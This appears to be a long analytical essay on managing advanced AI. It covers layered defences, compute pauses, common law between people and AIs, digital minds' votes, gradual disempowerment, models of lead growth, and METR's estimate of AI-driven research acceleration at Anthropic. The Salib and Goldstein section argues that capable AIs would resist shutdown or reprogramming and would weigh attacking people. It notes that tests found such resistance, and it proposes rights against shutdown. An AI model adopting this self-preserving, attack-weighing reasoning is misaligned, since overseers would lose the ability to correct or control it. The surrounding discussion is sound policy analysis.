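Drago and Laine propose making attacks harder before the most powerful tools spread. Suppliers would check who buys dangerous biological materials and screen orders for DNA, health agencies would monitor sewage for new germs, and AI would rewrite old, insecure software. Several imperfect defences can be strong together. If three independent defences each stopped 90 per cent of attempts, only one in a thousand would succeed. But if 80 people each tried once, there would be about an 8 per cent chance that at least one succeeded. Such defences would be a great improvement against most crimes, but an 8 per cent chance is frightening when the weapon could end civilisation.

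AI may also advance too fast for defences to be built in time. Buterin finds this the most compelling criticism of his programme. He would start with legal liability, possibly including liability for the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over to cause a catastrophe. Owner liability would give a laboratory or power company a strong reason to fix its security before an attack.

If that were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips could run only if three major international bodies signed a permission every week. The permission would cover every chip or none, so the signatories could not stop their rivals' machines and keep their own running. Consumer devices would be exempt, so Ann could keep her copy if it ran at home, while Ben would probably lose most of his thousand. The pause would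 narrow the gap between them, but it would also give three central bodies great power over a programme meant to decentralise.

### Keeping the strongest abilities for selected users

A model that finds security flaws can help a defender repair them or an attacker exploit them. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI limited their models' strongest cyber capabilities to selected users for safety, but this makes access unequal. Altman had already written that OpenAI might at times have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", and that it should quickly use its models to help secure critical infrastructure and open-source software.

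Restricting access to a new model can spread defences first. If the maintainers of a widely used program get the model early and repair their code, everyone who installs the update becomes safer, including people who never use the model. But if the selected users are mostly large companies that repair only their own systems, the security gap between them and everyone else grows. Meanwhile, attackers may get similar abilities from another developer or an open-weight model.

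The AI companies also gain power by choosing who gets access, although Altman's principles say that AI labs should not make the key decisions about AI by themselves. An independent body could choose the users and decide when to admit more. A small hospital with old software might still have no one who could use the model, so it would need help repairing its software as well as access.

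## The case for accepting unequal minds under common rules

Frail pensioners often live safely in houses that stronger, cleverer and richer neighbours would like to have. The neighbours leave them alone partly because the same law protects their own houses. Some writers hope common rules could protect people from much more capable minds in the same way. Others think capable minds will gain power slowly enough for institutions to adapt.

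### Law instead of shared values

In 2009 the economist Robin Hanson asked his students what kind of robots they would want in the future. Most wanted weak, stupid and short-lived ones. At a workshop around the same time, about two dozen experts would accept very capable robots but thought it essential that the robots have the right values. Hanson disagreed with both groups. His Overcoming Bias post *Prefer Law to Values* compares the choice to moving abroad. A sensible emigrant looks for a country where people will pay for her skills and won't rob her. She cares much less about how they answer surveys about values.

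Hanson expects people and robots to trade as productive partners as long as robots are not vastly more capable. Later, people would be more like retirees in a rich foreign country, with few skills to sell but savings to live on. They could prosper if robots kept the peace with people under the same law they used among themselves. Robots would own things and have disputes too, so a court that let strong robots take a person's house would give weaker robots reason to fear for their own property. Hanson presents this shared law as a condition of safety, but he does not predict that robots will adopt it.

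Instead of sharing common rules with people, robots could have one law for themselves and another for people. In the nineteenth century, for example, American courts protected settlers' land titles against other settlers while the government took land from Native Americans. Such a system needs a clear line between insiders and outsiders, but enhanced people and emulated brains might blur it.

Hanson also admits that newcomers who can vote might repeal the law, and that very unhappy ones might revolt. A reader of the post comments that markets stay fair only if something stops the most powerful from cheating. The reader thinks such a check might exist among many competing robots, but not under a single dominant one.

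In another post, *Seek Peace, Not Values* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that modest savings and secure property rights could let many of a person's descendants survive among richer strangers. The strangers might outbid the descendants for scarce luxuries such as houses with sea views, but the danger is greater if they also outbid them for necessities. If a family's savings grow at 3 per cent a year and the price of land grows at 5 per cent, the savings will buy only 38 per cent as much land after 50 years. The family could become unable to pay for food and housing even if no one breaks the law.

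### A reason to keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, explain why people and AI systems might both want to live under the same laws. They consider AI systems that can plan strategically, have goals that conflict with people's, and are roughly as powerful as people. Today the law treats any such system as property. An owner whose AI shares 40 per cent of the owner's goals would gain by replacing it with one that shares 80 per cent. The AI would have reason to resist, because it could not pursue its goals after being shut down or reprogrammed. Threats of punishment would hardly deter it, since it already expects to lose everything.

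Salib and Goldstein model this conflict as a game between people and AI systems. Each side can either attack, meaning try to disable the other permanently, or leave the other alone. In each pair of results, the first is for people.

| | AIs leave people alone | AIs attack |
|---|---|---|
| People leave AIs alone | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| People attack | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma. The numbers are based on the assumptions that fighting destroys value and that attackers have an advantage over defenders. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other assumptions would produce other games, but they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

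One possible remedy is to give AI systems a right not to be shut down or reprogrammed. Owners could still exploit them by making them work almost entirely for human ends. In the model, if people exploit the AIs and the AIs obey, people get 3,500 and the AIs get 1,500. The AIs obey because they would get only 1,000 by attacking, and people exploit them because they would get only 3,000 by leaving the AIs alone. But people would be less safe if they became kinder and left the AIs alone, because the AIs could then get 5,000 by attacking.

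The remedy also depends heavily on the numbers. Suppose a successful surprise attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. People would have to give the AIs more than 1,000 to keep them obedient, but less than 999 to still prefer exploiting them, so no amount would work. The AIs would also have reason to doubt any such promise, because people would lose something every year by keeping it. And if people expected the AIs to become stronger, they might attack while they still could.

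Trade can benefit both sides. If a seller values an item at 1 and a buyer values it at 6, both gain from a sale at 3. But either could gain more by taking what the other hands over and giving nothing back. Contract law removes this temptation by letting the victim sue. Salib and Goldstein would therefore let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies already can. An AI might then trade people a cancer cure for computing time to use on its own goals. They think AIs probably don't need political rights.

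Salib and Goldstein rely on a very large number of small contracts to make peace more valuable than war. A single contract in which the two sides agreed not to destroy each other would not work, because after a breach the destroyed side could not sue. Suppose that trade adds 150 a year to each side's result and that each side values each year 95 per cent as much as the year before. All future trade is then worth 150 × 20 = 3,000 to each side, bringing the value of lasting peace to 6,000, which is more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack. If trade were worth less than 100 a year, attacking would still be the better choice.

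Even when trade is valuable, each side in this example must trust the other, because a side that stays peaceful while the other attacks gets nothing. Contracts make peace possible here but don't guarantee it. They also make punishment more useful, since an AI with money and plans has something to lose.

This protection weakens as AI systems grow stronger. If a surprise attack were worth 20,000 to them, trade would have to bring them more than 850 a year to prevent it. Salib and Goldstein accept that AIs able to overpower humanity reliably might neither need people nor fear them. But they expect trade to remain worthwhile for longer than many people think, because of what economists call comparative advantage. For example, an AI might be able to design 100 machines or inspect 10 in an hour, while a person can design or inspect only one. The AI gives up ten designs for each inspection it does,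 while the person gives up only one. Both gain if the AI concentrates on design and gives the person five designs for each inspection.

An AI that trades with a person for work such as inspecting machines may stop doing so if the land and energy that keep the person alive could run another AI that inspects far more of them. The first AI would then gain more by taking those resources than by trading for the person's work. So trade can give AIs a reason to respect property for a time, but people would eventually need the law to protect them even when their work was worth very little.

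AXRP's *44* (2025), a podcast interview with Salib, covers whether companies could profitably build AI systems with these rights. A company might not spend billions of dollars on a system that could then keep its earnings. The law could entitle the company to a share of those earnings, but a large share would leave the AI with little to lose by attacking.

### How slowly intelligence might become power

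Common rules would have more time to adapt if intelligence took decades to turn into power. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect this in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building useful products and from getting people to adopt them. Adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work, especially where mistakes could cost lives. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to redesign them around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control and to spend a growing part of their work supervising AI. They have told critics that "normal" does not mean unimportant, since they count electricity as a normal technology too.

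The argument that institutions will adopt AI slowly is strongest for hospitals, courts and old companies. A new company that relied on AI from the start would have no old routines to change, and an army at war might accept risks that a hospital would not. If such adopters grew quickly, they could become powerful while most institutions were still deciding what to do.

Even rapid progress might not put one mind in charge. In *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, Magnus Vinding points out that a democratic government is mostly in power in its country, while even North Korea's government falls well short of absolute power. AI could "dominate" the world in either sense or in many others. Advanced software, emulated brains and heavily enhanced people might share power, under democratic rules in some places and autocratic ones elsewhere. Vinding thinks fast growth is much more likely to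 spread across an economy of machines than to happen inside one system, in which case laws and social values could influence many minds at once.

Having many centres of power makes it easier to find allies against any one of them, but does not guarantee ordinary people a say. Medieval Europe had many lords, and most gave their serfs very little say. Ordinary people would need some of the powerful minds to benefit from protecting them, or to want to protect them.

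### When equal treatment favours one side

Common rules usually promise equal treatment, but this might leave humans with almost nothing. Shulman and Bostrom consider digital minds whose interests matter morally in their own right. The energy that keeps one person alive for a month might keep ten such minds running for a year, which is 120 times as much life. Designers might also give them more intense and lasting pleasure than a human brain can produce, because evolution shaped human feelings for reproduction rather than happiness.

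Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a mind that gets far more well-being than a human from the same resources. A government whose only aim was to produce as much well-being as possible would give these minds everything and let humanity die out once people were no longer useful. Few people would accept that, but more familiar principles also create problems.

Suppose 1,000 people share $20 million a year equally as a basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Each gets $20,000. If a million digital minds join them on equal terms, everyone gets about $20. That would be plenty for a digital mind that costs $10 a year to run, but a person living on it would starve. Dividing the money according to how much good it does would probably send even more of it to the digital minds.

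Voting raises the same difficulty. In a country with 100 million human voters, a digital citizen who copied herself, with the number of copies doubling every month, would number 134 million after 27 months. If each copy had a vote and they all agreed, they could outvote everyone else and rewrite the laws on property and taxes. She would need only 20 months to change the result of an election that would otherwise be decided by a million votes. Anyone who could afford enough computers could decide an election this way.

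One remedy Shulman and Bostrom suggest is to make the creator of duplicates share a single vote with them. The 134 million copies would then have one vote between them. That seems fair while they are identical, but after ten years of separate experience they might differ as much as siblings. The law would also have to decide how much a mind must change before it stops being a copy. If one altered memory were enough to earn a full vote, the rule would achieve nothing.

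Governments could also limit copying directly. A creator might have to deposit enough money to support each new mind, or obtain one of a fixed number of permits. The deposit would protect the basic income but not elections, because a rich creator could pay for millions of voters. Permits would protect both but restrict reproduction much more severely. Shulman and Bostrom think such rules might be acceptable because societies would probably adopt them for humans too if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine.

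Giving humans special privileges would be simpler but harder to justify. One argument for it is that states already favour their own citizens over foreigners who need help more, but Shulman and Bostrom warn that people once used similar arguments to defend racial oppression. An appeal to social ties also might not exclude digital minds, since a digital assistant could be closer to a family than a stranger on another continent is.

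"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" sees promise in giving 99.99 per cent of resources to super-beneficiaries, minds that get far more well-being from resources than people do, and 0.01 per cent to people. If digital minds made the economy a million times larger, people's share would still be 100 times the size of today's entire economy, so people could be extremely rich. Somebody who wanted as much total well-being as possible would lose almost nothing by accepting this split.

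The harder problem is keeping the larger side from taking the remaining 0.01 per cent. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold the arrangement and would design their successors to want the same. Many people would object to parents who engineered a child's loyalties before birth. Digital minds may be different, since programmers have to choose some goals for them and might be able to avoid the inner conflict that such engineering could cause in a child.

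### If institutions no longer need people

Property and voting rights protect people only while courts, governments and markets uphold them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues, as Drago and Laine do, that these institutions serve people partly because the institutions depend on them. The paper distinguishes deliberate influence, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company, from the influence people have without trying, as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, and workers receive about 60 per cent of national income. Companies supply the coffee people want, for example, because people have wages to spend on it.

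Kulveit and colleagues expect that this unplanned influence would fade in politics, the economy and culture if AI systems did most of the work. Ideas that ruined the communities that held them used to die out with those communities, but AI systems could keep spreading such ideas without any human believers.

They also argue that trying to solve the problem in one area can make it worse in another. For example, if a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would come to depend on the government just as it stopped needing them.

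This could happen even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks, because competition pushes owners to leave more and more decisions to AI. Salib and Goldstein's contracts would do little to prevent it, since they mainly give people and AI systems a reason not to fight. By letting AI systems own property, the contracts might even speed up the shift of wealth away from people.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In one, people stay comfortable, perhaps richer than today, but have less and less influence over what happens. In the other, they can no longer afford necessities such as food and energy. Hanson's retirees would live in the first outcome, which he considers a success. Kulveit and colleagues call it an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct the world's resources. This part of the disagreement is about what people should want, so evidence about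 AI can't settle it.

Kulveit and colleagues mention the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its strong position at the start. Many of these families kept their estates for generations, so the example supports the researchers' fear of lost influence better than their fear of destitution.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that accounts of how humans lose influence leave out the pressures that would counter the loss. People who expect to lose their jobs or rights can organise, and they react to what they believe about a technology as well as to what it does. A sound bank can fail because its customers believe it will. In the same way, the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a social upheaval before such AI exists. The employees' letter and the bill to outlaw superintelligence, both from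 2026, show that some people have already begun to push back.

In considering resistance, Kulveit and colleagues expect AI companies to spend their growing wealth on influencing politicians and public opinion, and they warn that AI could help governments stop protests before they start. Resistance is therefore more likely to work while employers and governments still need people. Jedlička claims only that resistance could slow, reverse or suddenly redirect the changes, not that it would end well. A violent upheaval could destroy the common rules as well as the threat to them.

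Another possible reply is that many societies support people whose work they don't need, including pensioners and people with severe disabilities. But these people have the support of relatives and of fellow citizens who expect to grow old, and those supporters can vote and do work that others need. If nobody needed any human's work, people would have to rely on the goodwill of digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom's proposal to create minds that want to protect people would provide that goodwill, but it requires a reliable way to give AI systems lasting goals, which Salib and Goldstein say nobody has today.

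### What each side would expect first

Kulveit and colleagues would look for a fall in workers' share of national income, which has barely changed in the United States for over a century. They would also track how many major business decisions AI systems make, how much money those systems spend without supervision, and whether laws become too complex for people to follow. Wages may be a poor early warning, because in a simplified model they present, wages rise during the first stage of automation and collapse before it is complete. A decade of rising pay would therefore be consistent with both their account and their critics'.

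If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, we can expect AI to master difficult tasks years before most organisations change how they work, and people to keep making the important decisions. Jedlička's argument implies that protests, new political movements and sharp differences between countries will appear before AI has replaced most workers.

Salib and Goldstein predict that, under today's law, owners will shut down or retrain AI systems with unwanted goals, and that capable systems will resist. They say tests have already found resistance in existing models. One way to test their remedy would be to let some AI systems own modest assets and make contracts, and then check whether the systems kept their agreements when they could have gained by cheating.

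The clearest test of Hanson's view would be in a country where workers' share of income had fallen far. If ordinary people there could still win lawsuits against the owners of AI and vote for taxes those owners opposed, that would suggest that common rules can outlast the need for human work. If people began to lose such cases and their votes stopped changing policy, Kulveit and colleagues' account would look more likely.

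## Whether an early lead grows or closes

Shared rules are easier to keep if no company or country gets far ahead of the rest. If a company builds the best AI a few months before its rivals, they may copy it and catch up, or the company may use it to speed up its own research and pull further ahead. The outcome depends on how much each gain in capability speeds up the next, and on how fast rivals can copy the leader.

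### A model of a lead

Let *A* be the leader's capability, and suppose that it grows according to

d*A*/d*t* = *cA*<sup>φ</sup>,

where *c* is a positive constant and φ sets the strength of the feedback. If φ is 0, capability rises by the same amount every month. If φ is 1, it rises by the same percentage every month. Above 1, the percentage itself goes up as capability rises. Hibbard's loop between wealth and intelligence could have any of these values.

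If a follower makes the same progress four months later, φ is 0.5, and both start from almost nothing, the capability of each is proportional to the square of the time since it started. After a year the leader is (12/8)² = 2.25 times as capable as the follower, but after ten years only (120/116)² = 1.07 times. The ratio shrinks towards 1 whenever φ is below 1, although in this example the absolute difference keeps growing.

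If φ is exactly 1, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's stays constant. A leader whose capability doubles every four months stays twice as capable as a follower four months behind.

If φ is above 1, the equation makes capability infinite on a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Nothing real can become infinitely capable, so physical limits must slow progress before then, but the equation may hold for a while. If φ is 2 and the singular date is *T*, with time in months, the leader's capability is 1/(*c*(*T* − *t*)) and that of a follower four months behind is 1/(*c*(*T* − *t* + 4)). The table sets the leader's capability at 1 a year before the singular date.

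| Months before the singular date | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4 | 5 |
| ¼ | 48 | 2.8 | 17 |

The follower is four months behind in every row. The ratio grows because the leader gains more and more in four months.

The equation leaves out inputs that come from outside the loop, such as computing power bought with investors' money. If these inputs grow at a steady rate *n* and multiply the pace of research, and φ is below 1, capability settles into steady growth at the rate *n*/(1 − φ). A follower who stays four months behind in everything, including these inputs, then remains behind by a constant ratio. If the follower can buy the same inputs at the same time as the leader, the ratio between their capabilities still moves toward 1. Access to chips and money can therefore decide whether a lead lasts even when the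 feedback is weak.

### What copying changes

A follower who can copy does not have to repeat all the leader's work. Let *F* be the follower's capability, and suppose that copying closes the gap at a monthly rate *k*:

d*F*/d*t* = *cF*<sup>φ</sup> + *k*(*A* − *F*).

With φ at 2, the ratio between leader and follower falls while *k* is larger than *cF*, the follower's own monthly growth rate, and rises once *cF* exceeds *k*. In the first row of the table, the follower is growing at about 6 per cent a month. If copying starts then with *k* at 0.1, the ratio dips from 1.33 to 1.30 before rising again. A month before the singular date, it is about 1.9, compared with 5 without copying. With *k* at 0.5, it is only about 1.01 by then, so the lead has almost disappeared.

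Growth that speeds up without limit eventually outpaces a constant rate of copying. But AI could speed up copying too. Suppose the copying rate *k* is a fixed multiple *m* of the leader's growth rate. If *m* is 1 or more, the ratio falls towards 1 even though φ is 2. If *m* is one half, the ratio settles at 2. Strong feedback therefore makes a lead grow without limit only if *k* fails to rise in proportion to the leader's growth rate.

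### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A high ratio would not be enough to give the leader what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for "complete world domination", because the leader also needs time to use its greater capability. In the table, the leader is more than five times as capable as the follower only in the last month before the singular date, and the follower would reach the same level four months later. To dominate the world, the leader would have to build weapons, take over industries or cripple its rival within those few months.

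A country might instead gain such an advantage through economic growth alone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by the researcher Tom Davidson, examines how. Countries have recently doubled their output roughly every 30 years, and economies that grow at the same rate keep the same relative sizes. If AI and robots could do all work, a country could use its output to build more of them, which would produce more output. Davidson expects growth to keep accelerating as a result, though he notes that most economists do not expect AI to speed it up significantly.

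His graphs use the φ = 2 case, with a country's output in place of *A*. A smaller economy is further back on the same curve, and the leader eventually produces more than 99 per cent of the world's output. Suppose a group of countries produces 60 per cent of world output and starts out growing at 3 per cent a year, while the remaining countries trade among themselves. The group would reach 90 per cent of world output when its economy was doubling in about a year, and 99 per cent when it was doubling in about a month. Davidson thinks that, at the limits of technology, labour and infrastructure could double in weeks.

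Countries that trade with one another grow more like a single economy, so the largest would not automatically pull ahead. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and the countries that produce the rest could form a bloc and outgrow it. To outgrow a bloc of all the others, a country would need more than half of world output. Davidson finds it plausible that AI could raise the United States' share above half. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

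Cutting off trade would be expensive, since no country can make advanced chips alone. The United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about building the machines that print them. But if every country's output fell to a third of its previous level, a leader with more than half of the total would still have more than half. Once economies doubled every few weeks, it could recover quickly. The leader might not even have to cut off trade, because it could use the threat of doing so to demand terms that preserved its lead.

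Davidson is less sure that a leader could stop others from copying. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades by adopting existing technology, and the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model on training methods from American companies. Even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, with a graph of how performance improved with more computing, made similar systems much easier to build. A leader that wanted to prevent copying would have to stop spies and hackers, keep its chips and robots out of foreign laboratories, and forbid its companies from making profitable sales abroad.

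Those companies would have strong reasons to sell. Much of the value of advanced AI would come from combining it with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are outside the leading country. For example, German workers might use American AI to learn how to build robots with the machines they already have. The robots would be in Germany, where they could build the next generation, and the German government could tax them.

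Davidson therefore concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it tries hard and coordinates its actions. He thinks the most likely way is for the United States and its allies to extend their export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that seized power in one country might also make that country outgrow the rest, because obedient AI systems would let the group block sales that private companies wanted to make.

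A bloc that leaves others behind could set a dangerous example for its own members. If 100 people each had an equal share of the economy, 51 of them could form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson doubts that this fear would always deter them, since a shared ideology might hold a bloc together and a government can stop part of its own country from breaking away. His answer is persuasive for a single country but less so for an alliance, whose members have their own armies and whose governments may change.

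Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country could also grow by seizing resources in space. If a country with 60 per cent of world output could take more than 90 per cent of the solar system's resources, that would turn a modest lead into an overwhelming one. If countries instead took shares in proportion to their economies, the leader could make its existing dominance permanent but not increase it. Davidson thinks a single company is less likely to be able to outgrow everyone else, but still finds this "strikingly plausible".

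### Would copying speed up too?

One of Davidson's readers thought he had overestimated how much copying would help rivals catch up. The reader argued that people spy, take products apart and refit factories at human speed, however fast the leader is moving. If the leader progressed 100 times as fast as today, a six-month lead would equal 50 years of progress at today's rate, and a rival that needed a year to copy a product would end up with one that was long out of date. The reader also expected leaks to stop, because AI systems rather than thousands of engineers would hold the secrets. Davidson replied that AI should speed up copying as much as invention, since a copier begins with clues the inventor never had.

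They had different followers in mind. The reader imagined people with no comparable AI, for whom *k* would stay roughly constant while the leader's growth rate rose sharply. Davidson imagined Europeans using American AI, or Chinese AI that was only somewhat worse, so that *k* would rise too. He conceded that a six-month lag might leave a follower's AI far too weak during an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast growth driven by AI systems that build better ones. But if AI progress then levelled off while countries still had years of factory-building ahead, the follower could get equally good AI and use it to catch up.

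The remaining disagreement was about how quickly AI could transform physical industry. The reader thought a leader might control more than half of the world's useful machinery within about six months, and could then safely cut everyone else off. Davidson saw several obstacles, including that ASML could demand a large share of the profits or wait and deal with the follower instead. The reader answered that superintelligent AI might hack ASML, buy it or hire its suppliers.

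The reader accepted that a head start would not always be enough. A small country with 5 per cent of the world's computing power would probably lose its lead to a country with more than ten times as much. The larger country would have a higher value of *c* in the equation, so it could overtake without copying anything.

### Dominance without an intelligence explosion

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, studies leads that become permanent for economic reasons. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as an early lead that feedback within the economy keeps widening until the follower can no longer restore the balance in time. The definition requires only that the leader be able to dominate, whether or not it wants to.

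Sytsma follows a leading bloc and a following one. Let *x* be the gap in the quality of their AI and *z* the gap in how widely they use it, both measured as logarithms of the ratio between the blocs. Without the temporary head starts and hardware limits in his full model, the gaps change as follows:

d*x*/d*t* = −*ax* + *bz*

d*z*/d*t* = *rx* − *sz*.

The rates *a* and *s* measure how fast the follower catches up. The term *bz* is included because a bloc that uses AI widely learns how to improve it, and *rx* is included because better AI is worth using more widely. A catch-up rate of 0.14 a year would, on its own, halve a gap in about five years.

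Suppose both catch-up rates are 0.14. If *b* and *r* are both 0.1, two equal gaps shrink by 4 per cent a year and halve in about 17 years. If *b* and *r* are both 0.2, the gaps grow by 6 per cent a year and double in about 12 years. Because the gaps are logarithms, doubling one turns a twofold lead into a fourfold lead. The lead grows in the second case even though better AI does not directly speed up AI research. An intelligence explosion is sufficient for lasting dominance in Sytsma's model, but this example shows that it is not necessary.

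A bloc that earns more from AI can also build more data centres, use more AI and earn still more. Suppose capital receives a third of income and both blocs have the same capital per person, but the leader's technology is four times as productive and its AI gives it twice as much effective labour per person. The leader's income per person is then (4 × 2)<sup>2/3</sup> = 4 times the follower's, and it can spend the difference on hardware that the follower cannot afford.

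Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions and found that an early lead could either close or grow, and that both outcomes were robust. In some simulations, copying and the slow movement of capital gradually reduced the lead. In others, a modest lead compounded into extreme dominance, including cases in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. Followers gained far more by acting while the gap was small. They could delay or avoid dominance that came from accumulated use and investment, but had much less success once an intelligence explosion was under way.

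These results depend on the strong simplifying assumptions that AI replaces human labour perfectly, works reliably and never escapes control, and that the strength of each feedback stays constant. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster as the gap widened, a lead that grows without limit under these assumptions would instead level off, though at a very large size. His simulations show that lasting dominance is possible under many assumptions, but they do not estimate how probable it is.

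Combining Sytsma's catch-up rate with the first equation shows that, for a small lead, the logarithm of the ratio grows at roughly (φ − 1)*g* − *k*, where *g* is the leader's growth rate. If φ is 1.1 and *k* is 0.14 a year, the lead closes when capability rises less than about fourfold a year and grows when it rises faster. Followers who caught up when technology advanced slowly could therefore fall behind when it advances quickly, even if the feedback is no stronger and they copy just as fast.

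### How far behind followers are

Followers are currently only months behind. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that open-weight models were about three months behind the best models until October 2025 and have been about four months behind since January 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, puts the lag at four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind. Different companies have led Epoch's index of AI capabilities, so none of them has made a lead in released models permanent.

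But φ cannot be inferred from a steady lag in months, because in the basic model the follower stays four months behind whatever the value of φ. A steady lag also does not prove that followers are copying, since they might be doing the same research a little later. The lag has to be combined with the speed of progress. If the leaders now advance twice as fast, a four-month lag represents what used to be eight months of progress.

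Comparisons of released models can also understate a lead. Suppose a leader keeps a new model to itself for four months, and a follower releases an equally good one a month after finishing it. If the releases are four months apart, the follower finished seven months after the leader. The comparison would overstate the lead if the follower waited longer than the leader.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026 and was using unreleased models in its own research. A company may hold back a model to test it, to sell access only to selected users or to observe a waiting period. During that time, the company can learn from the model while rivals cannot study its answers.

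### What METR found at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on unpublished internal data from Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company, examined figures on test scores, computing power and staff numbers, and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

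Most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Their estimate covered only well-specified tasks, and they said they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

Their main measurement used Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, which combines scores on many tests. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny adds that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

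When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the index might have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. The difference matters for leads because a company that speeds up alone can catch the leader or pull away from the rest, whereas the companies' order need not change if they all speed up equally.

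A faster rise in scores does not prove that AI caused the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. If the effects of these causes add together, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier rate. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI was mainly assisting them, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

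Employees gave much higher figures in informal polls, estimating that the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because faster individuals do not make a whole company equally fast. By Amdahl's law, which gives the overall speedup when only part of a task gets faster, a 12-fold gain on 55 per cent of the work would make the whole only about twice as fast if the rest took as long as before.

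### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic had been more cautious in public, saying in its August risk report that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In September, Anthropic still reported no sustained doubling. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

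Much of the difference between "almost double" and "double" comes from which models are included. Mowshowitz observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old pace. The unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend, and adding them raised the estimate to 1.9 from the figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model. Mowshowitz also notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

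Outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave both safety and commercial reasons in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing the evidence "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". A leader that keeps its methods secret slows copying, whatever its motive. One company can do this by editing a report, whereas Davidson's leading country would have to control a whole economy.

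METR acknowledges in its summary that its estimate may be too high, because the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to verify or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. The estimate may also be too low, because some growth rates rose again recently or because further automation will speed up research more. METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about several possible bottlenecks during the assessment and was not confident.

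### What value of φ fits the evidence

METR measured how fast test scores rose, not φ. To get from one to the other, suppose that points on the index measure the logarithm of capability, so that a steady rise in points means steady percentage growth. Suppose also that feedback caused all of the speed-up, and that capability rose by a factor *G* between the earlier period and the later one. The growth rate then rose by a factor of *G*<sup>φ − 1</sup>, so

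φ = 1 + ln(speed-up) / ln *G*.

| Speed-up | φ if capability rose 10-fold | φ if capability rose 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| 1.4 | 1.15 | 1.05 |
| 1.9 | 1.28 | 1.09 |
| 2.9 | 1.46 | 1.15 |

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year. At that rate, *G* would be roughly 20, because the midpoints of METR's two periods are about 16 months apart. With a speed-up of 1.9, φ would then be about 1.2. Davidson's graphs use a φ of 2, which would fit only if capability had risen just 1.9-fold between the periods. But his graphs concern whole economies, so data on AI research cannot settle the value of φ for them.

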